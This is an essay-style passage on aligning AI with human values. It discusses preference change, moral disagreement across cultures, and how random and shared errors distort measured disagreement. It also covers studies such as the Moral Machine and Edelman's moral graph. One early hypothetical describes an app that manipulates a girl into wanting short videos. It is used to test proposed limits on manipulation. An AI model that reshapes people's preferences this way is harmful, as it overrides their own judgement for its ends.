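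Their model has five quantities that change over time: the state of the world, the person's preferences, her beliefs, what the AI does, and how it presents information or asks questions. The first three depend on all five at the previous moment. Her preferences are therefore part of what the system affects, whereas standard methods treat them as a fixed target outside it. The AI can't observe her preferences or beliefs directly, so it would still have to separate the two, as the city does with Ben.

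If an assistant changes what a person wants, someone has to decide whether to judge the assistant's actions by her old preferences or her new ones. Suppose a girl dislikes practising the piano and values a year of lessons at −2, but the lessons would lead her to love music and value them at 5. Doing nothing is worth 0 to her either way. Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed a cautious rule, under which an AI's plan must be at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person might have. The lessons fail because she now values them below 0. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend doing nothing.

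One of their own tests measures how dissatisfied the person would be, by her final preferences, with the path that led to them, and allows only limited dissatisfaction. The lessons pass this test. But suppose a different girl thinks short videos are a waste of time, and an app gets her hooked on them. She too might value the year at −2 beforehand and 5 afterwards, in which case the app would pass too.

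To exclude such cases, Kanwal and Tran add other limits, including limits on manipulation and on conflict between a person's immediate wants and her longer-term commitments. If the girl still wishes she read more books, the videos create a conflict that the AI should avoid. If the app has also removed that wish, no conflict remains, and the designers have to rely on the limit on manipulation. They would then need to explain why the app manipulated one girl while the piano teacher educated the other, although both girls are glad of the result.

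## Whether people share values beneath their errors

Yudkowsky's AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed, so it would do little if people still wanted different things when they were informed and thinking clearly. Some philosophers think such people would mostly want the same things, because people already share values that their mistakes hide. That could mean that everyone has the same final values, or that everyone has the same values but weights them differently. Alternatively, people's final values may differ.

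Ana and Ben had the same final values and disagreed about sentencing only because Ben had the wrong figure for reoffending. Dora also valued punishment, and added 20 points for a long sentence. Suppose another resident, Carl, has the same beliefs as Dora and values the same things, but adds only 10 points. He values longer sentences at −40 and rehabilitation at −35, so he chooses rehabilitation, while Dora chose longer sentences.

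To have any content, the claim that people share values has to mean that nearly everyone gives each value some positive weight. If a weight of zero counted, Ana would share Dora's values while giving punishment no weight, and any two people would share all their values. A resident who thinks suffering is always bad, even for the guilty, would be a counterexample, because he would subtract points where Dora adds them.

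Researchers who write about human values are often much vaguer than this. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, most of which do not define values.

### Whether agreeing on the facts would be enough

Moral realists believe there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Many of them expect most moral disagreement to disappear as people learn the facts and reason better, since it would be odd if careful people could never agree on discoverable truths. Richard Boyd wrote in 1988 that "agreement on nonmoral issues would eliminate almost all disagreement" about everyday moral questions.

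The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) lists several ways to explain disagreement without giving up this hope. People who argue about the death penalty often disagree about its effects. Self-interest makes some people resist moral views that would condemn what they want to do. David Brink argues that most people have never reflected systematically on their moral beliefs. Derek Parfit thought it too early to give up on agreement because secular moral reasoning has a short history. Other disagreements may be only apparent. If one society accepts polygamy and another rejects it, both may be applying the same principle to different conditions.

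Mark Alfano, a philosopher who works on moral psychology, takes a similar view. According to *Moral Psychology*, a Syndicate discussion of his book, he thinks most disagreements arise because people weigh shared values differently or don't know the facts.

John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and others reply that some disagreements would survive any amount of information. Their best-known example comes from research that Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen published in 1996 on white Americans in the South and the North. Nisbett and Cohen argued that the South has a culture of honour, in which a man is expected to answer an insult with violence, and traced it to herders who needed a fierce reputation to protect their animals.

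The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Psychology*, which Doris co-wrote, describes an experiment in which researchers sent hundreds of employers letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. In one version, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief.

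Doris and his co-authors can't think of a fact that would end the disagreement between northerners and southerners. Both groups would accept that the dead man had insulted the applicant. Self-interest doesn't explain the difference either, because the southern employers were judging a stranger. Learning that the culture of honour leads to more violence might change some southerners' minds, but others might think honour is worth the violence.

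Doris and colleagues reported another study, in which American and Chinese students read about a town where a riot would kill many people unless the authorities punished someone for a murder. The authorities framed an innocent man. The American students tended to think this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to think it was right. The researchers also asked factual questions, such as whether the riots would have caused suffering, and the two groups gave similar answers.

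In a 2010 paper on omission bias, Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser reported that rural Mayan people in Mexico did not judge a harmful act worse than an equally harmful failure to act. Mayan people in a nearby city and internet users in Western countries did. If Baron is right that this distinction is a mistake, the city dwellers might give it up on reflection and agree with the villagers, but if it is a moral principle, the two groups may have different values.

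### Objections to the evidence for lasting disagreement

Critics have questioned whether these studies show real disagreements about values. Some think northerners and southerners differ only in how strongly they disapprove of violence, or in how willing they are to forgive it. In *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, Fitzpatrick (2014) points out that the Chinese students tended to blame the townspeople for what happened to the innocent man. The students apparently cared about his liberty too, but gave more weight to peace in the town than the Americans did.

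Fitzpatrick's main objection is that both groups were probably relying on quick moral intuitions picked up from the people around them. If neither group had reflected carefully, their answers can't show what they would think if they did. He doesn't claim that the groups would agree after careful reflection, only that Doris and colleagues have not yet shown that they wouldn't.

This objection makes the dispute very hard to settle. Philosophers don't agree on what careful reflection involves, or on whether emotion distorts the judgements it influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that confident estimates of how much disagreement would survive may be premature. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, goes further and argues that disagreement among real people is no evidence about what perfectly rational people would think. He would rather ask what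 real people believe in reasonably good conditions, and he doubts that ignorance of the facts explains much of their disagreement. One of his examples is an eighteenth-century crowd that cheered at a public execution by torture, even though the spectators could see that the man was in agony.

Fitzpatrick may be right that the two groups of students share their basic values, but they could still disagree about the innocent man. To agree, they would also need the same view of how much a riot matters compared with one man's freedom, and no fact about the town settles that. The claim that people share values but weight them differently is therefore much less comforting than it sounds. C. D. Meyers argued in 2013 that people in moral disputes agree about moral values. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement*, a 2023 dissertation, rejects his argument as a defence of moral realism.

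### Dividing a dispute into beliefs and values

Researchers can study a political dispute by asking people separately what they think a policy would do and what they think is fair. Stefanie Stantcheva did this in a 2021 study of American opinions about income and estate taxes. Views about fairness, redistribution and government accounted for most of the differences in policy opinions that she could explain. Beliefs about how taxes affect the economy mattered much less. Showing participants a short video about how taxes redistribute money increased their support for progressive taxes, while a video about the economic costs of taxes had little effect on policy views.

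These results suggest that Americans disagree about taxes more because of their values than because of their beliefs about economics. But a view of government is partly a belief about what politicians will do with the money. And if people have thought about fairness but half guess when a survey asks how taxes affect the economy, their economic answers will be noisy and predict their policy views poorly, even if their actual economic beliefs matter a great deal.

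There may also be no single correct way to divide a disagreement between errors and values. Suppose a resident, Ed, shares Ben's false belief that 55% of offenders would reoffend after rehabilitation and, like Dora, gives long sentences 20 points. He chooses longer sentences, while Ana chooses rehabilitation. Correcting only his belief would put him in Dora's position, and changing only his values would put him in Ben's, so in either case he would still choose longer sentences. He would agree with Ana only if we changed both. Whichever we change first, the remaining disagreement will seem to come from the other.

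### How errors create and hide disagreement

Random errors make people with identical values look different. Suppose two residents have exactly the same values and beliefs and answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. Each gives the wrong answer by her own standards with probability e, independently of the other. They disagree whenever exactly one of them errs:

disagreement from error alone = 2e(1 − e)

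If e is 15%, they disagree on 25.5% of the questions. A pollster could easily mistake this for a serious difference in outlook.

If they really do differ on some questions, the formula has to allow for errors that make them agree. Let q be the disagreement from error alone and d the share of questions on which they would disagree if neither made errors. Then:

observed disagreement = q + d(1 − 2q)

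With q at 25.5%, an observed disagreement of 40% implies a real disagreement of about 30%. Errors pull the observed figure towards 50%, so they also make people who mostly disagree look more alike. Two residents who really differ on 80% of questions would appear to disagree on only about 65%.

In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, models of one person's decisions from different sessions disagreed on 20% of pairs of patients, and models of two different people disagreed on 27%. If the 20% is all error, the formula gives a real disagreement of 0.07 / 0.60, or about 12%. So most of the apparent disagreement between two people could be inconsistency within each of them. This estimate is rough because some participants may have changed their views between sessions.

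The calculation also assumes that errors are equally likely on every question, although people make far more of them on close calls. Suppose two people with the same values never err on half the questions and err 30% of the time on the rest. Each errs 15% of the time overall, but they disagree on 21% of the questions, not the 25.5% expected if their errors were spread evenly. A researcher who used only the average error rate would attribute too much disagreement to error and so underestimate how much people's values differ.

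Errors that people share make their values look more alike than they are. Suppose two residents' values differ on 30% of questions, but the wording of a fifth of all questions leads both to say yes whatever they value. If those questions are otherwise typical, the residents' answers will differ on only 24% of all questions.

Shared misinformation can hide a difference in values completely. If everyone in the city believed Ben's figure of 55%, then Ana, Ben, Carl and Dora would all choose longer sentences. Once they learned that the true figure was 35%, Ana, Ben and Carl would switch to rehabilitation, but Dora would not. This is a problem for the view that disagreement will shrink as people learn more, because some of today's agreement may also depend on mistakes.

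### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide the differences between people's judgements into three parts. Level noise is the difference between people's average judgements, as when one judge is harsher overall than another. Pattern noise is the difference in how people respond to particular cases, as when a generally lenient judge is hard on fraud. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgements of the same case at different times.

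They illustrate this with a study in which 208 American federal judges set sentences for the same 16 invented cases. The sentences for a given case had a standard deviation of 3.4 years. Level noise and pattern noise each had a standard deviation of 2.4 years, and their squares add up to about the square of the total (2.4² + 2.4² ≈ 3.4²). Each judge saw each case only once, so the figure for pattern noise includes occasion noise.

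Here is a smaller example, in which Ana and Dora each set sentences for burglary and fraud on many occasions. These are their average answers in months:

| | Burglary | Fraud | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Dora | 26 | 18 | 22 |
| Average | 18 | 16 | 17 |

Ana's average is 5 months below the overall average and Dora's is 5 months above, which gives a level variance of 25. If that were the only difference between them, Ana would give 13 months for burglary and 11 for fraud, while Dora would give 23 and 21. Each of their actual averages is 3 months away from these numbers, so the pattern variance is 9. If their answers also vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 4 months, the occasion variance is 16 and the total variance is 50.

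Kahneman and colleagues would count all 50 as noise if Ana and Dora were judges, because a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge gets the case. But Ana and Dora are residents whose opinions the city wants to know. Only 16 of the 50 comes from inconsistency within each woman. The other 34 could come entirely from what they believe and value. Dora may be hard on burglars because she thinks people who break into homes deserve to suffer more than people who steal by email. Ana may give longer sentences for fraud because she thinks fraudsters are more likely to reoffend.

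So a stable pattern in someone's answers may be the best evidence of how her values differ from other people's. If the city corrected the answers until Ana and Dora agreed, it would remove what it was trying to measure. Instead, the city could average out the occasion noise, tell Ana how often burglars and fraudsters reoffend, and see whether her pattern changes. If her pattern does change, at least part of the difference between her and Dora came from a belief.

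### Which values people rank highest around the world

International surveys average out much of the random error in individual answers, and they show a lot of agreement. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) used a survey in which people rated 56 or 57 values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). The researchers grouped most of these values into ten types. They had representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, plus about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries and 19,000 students in 54.

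Benevolence came first on average in all three sets of samples. Self-direction (thinking and acting independently) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) came next. Power came last, with tradition and stimulation just above it. In 83% of the samples, the average ratings correlated at 0.80 or higher with the worldwide average.

A correlation of 0.80 means the worldwide pattern accounts for 64% of the variation in a sample's ratings of the ten types, so real differences between countries are still possible. The averages also hide differences within countries. Suppose in every country, half the people rate freedom at 6 and security at 2, and the other half do the reverse. Every country would have the same averages, but two people chosen at random would have opposite priorities half the time. Schwartz and Bardi stress that people within a society have quite different priorities.

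People may also rate a value highly because it sounds good. Schwartz and Bardi answer that the ratings predict behaviour such as voting and choice of occupation, and that tests in Finland and Israel found no link between people's ratings and their tendency to present themselves in a good light.

People could agree perfectly on the ratings and still want different outcomes. In Schwartz's scheme, benevolence is concern for the people one is close to. Two villages could both rate it highest and still fight over a river, each for the sake of its own children.

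### Cooperation in 60 societies

Anthropologists have written detailed accounts of societies that surveys seldom reach. In 2019, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse used such accounts to test whether people everywhere approve of cooperation. As *Trust and Cooperation* explains, their theory predicts seven kinds of moral value, each solving a problem of living together: family values, group loyalty, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness and property rights.

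The researchers searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for passages that described these kinds of behaviour as morally good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed that he was not afraid of others. People there seem to recognise property rights but sometimes value bravery more.

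Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work in 2024 to another 196 societies, using a program that counted words associated with each of the seven values. They again found most of the values in most societies and in every region of the world. Counting words is cruder than having people read the passages, because a passage can mention loyalty without approving of it, but the researchers checked the program's results against the earlier coding by hand.

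These studies are good evidence that people in very different societies give positive weight to the same broad values, but much weaker evidence about how people rank them. A southern employer and a northern one could both approve of bravery and still disagree about the man who killed someone in a fight. The theory may also leave out some values. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that it neglects the moral role of disgust, which matters to people who think some acts are impure even if they harm nobody.

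### The Moral Machine and diverging national values

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, people had to choose between values by deciding whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Across the world, people tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

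The strength of these preferences varied. The researchers sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 participants into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes many Asian countries. The preference for sparing humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster, which includes much of Latin America. People seem to give different weights to much the same values, but the participants were volunteers and mostly young men, so they don't represent their countries.

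The form of the question may also have made people appear to have some preferences they don't. In 2020 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added an option that the Moral Machine lacked, treating both groups equally, and most people chose it when the groups differed in features such as gender or social status. The Moral Machine would have recorded many of them as preferring one group.

Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found that countries' values grew further apart between 1981 and 2022. Their *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) analysed surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries. Values about tolerance and self-expression, such as whether homosexuality can be justified, diverged most, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, but neighbouring countries became more alike.

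Random error can't easily explain this trend, because random errors mostly cancel out in national averages. Shared bias might explain part of it. If people in one country have become embarrassed to admit disapproving of homosexuality, their answers will change more than their values do. Some of the difference could also come from beliefs, because a person who thinks God forbids something may condemn it for that reason alone. But a realist who calls that a factual mistake has to expect people to settle their religious disagreements before they agree about morality.

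The trend is compatible with Schwartz and Bardi's findings, because people agree more easily on broader values. A Swede and a Pakistani could both put benevolence first and power last, and still disagree about whether two men should be allowed to marry.

### What people mean by truthfulness

People may also agree on a word while meaning different things by it. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed how 1,500 people in 75 countries said an AI language model should behave. The answers came from PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent scores.

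Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of the answers. No other value was requested in even a quarter of them, and nobody asked for an untruthful AI. But people who explained what they meant by truth meant different things. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide, some wanted it to rely on experts or reputable sources, and others wanted it to state unpopular views and reject political correctness. An AI that followed expert consensus on a disputed question would satisfy some of these people and annoy others.

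Requests for an unbiased AI had the same problem. One participant objected to a white, male, European viewpoint, and another to a "woke/liberal" one. A developer who counted both as votes for neutrality would record agreement between two people who would probably disagree about which answers were neutral.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also found open disagreement. Of the 15% of people who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Among those who mentioned limits on what an AI may say, 65% favoured them and 23% opposed them.

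The different definitions of truthfulness don't necessarily come from different final values. Two people may both want true answers, but one trusts official experts and the other thinks experts hide inconvenient facts. They disagree about whom to believe, and a good record of which experts had been right could in principle bring them closer.

The low numbers for other values are also weak evidence of disagreement. Participants wrote about 40 words each, and someone who asked for accuracy without mentioning kindness may well want both. Classifying the answers also added noise. Two researchers who independently classified a tenth of them reached an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If researchers often disagree about which values an answer expresses, some of the apparent differences between participants must come from the classification.

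### Edelman's interviews about values

Joe Edelman, co-founder of the Meaning Alignment Institute, thinks careful questioning reveals much more agreement than one would expect from political arguments. In *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024), an interview with Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast, he separates political slogans and social norms from what he calls sources of meaning, the ways of living that people personally find meaningful. He says people fight over the slogans and norms but mostly agree on the sources of meaning beneath them.

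Edelman gives three reasons why this agreement is hard to see. First, people argue about freedom or authority in general, although each matters more in some situations than in others. Second, they express their values in ways that provoke the other side. For example, the slogan "My body, my choice" divides Americans, but he says few object to the idea that people grow by wrestling with their own decisions. Third, people may not have thought of the best value for a situation, and will often accept a wiser one when they see it.

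Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a method based on these ideas with a representative sample of 500 Americans. Participants considered how a chatbot should respond to a difficult message, such as one from a Christian girl thinking about having an abortion. An AI model interviewed them about what they thought mattered in that situation and summarised their answers on a "values card". Participants then compared pairs of cards and said whether someone who moved from one value to the other would have become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", in which arrows point from each value to ones that participants considered wiser.

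Among participants, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if others had not judged their value to be the wisest. Neither figure measures how much participants agreed, since people can call an election fair even after their candidate loses. Edelman says in the interview that participants converged on the new values they saw, which supports his claim more directly.

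Some of this agreement may come from the method. Participants judged each change of values after reading an invented story about someone who had made it and learned from experience. A story like that could make almost any change sound like progress. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, some people revised their choices to fit rules designed to be absurd. Researchers could test whether the stories influenced participants by giving half of them a story in which the change goes the other way.

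Edelman's definition of values also makes agreement more likely, because it leaves out many of the things people disagree about. Greenberg says that some people want to live as long as possible, while others would mind a painless death only because of its effect on those they left behind. Edelman replies that this doesn't seem to be a difference in sources of meaning. He accepts that some people find security more meaningful and others prefer risk, but thinks most can relate to both, though "the amounts will be different". On this view, most people share these values but weight them differently, and Carl and Dora show how such people can still vote against each other.

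The abortion example also shows how much the agreement depends on the question. One card is about whether the chatbot can encourage the girl to make her own choice, and another is about whether it can help her find people with more life experience to talk to. A supporter and an opponent of legal abortion could both approve of a chatbot that did both. A legislature can't combine their views so easily, because it has to decide whether she may have the abortion if she still wants one after those conversations.
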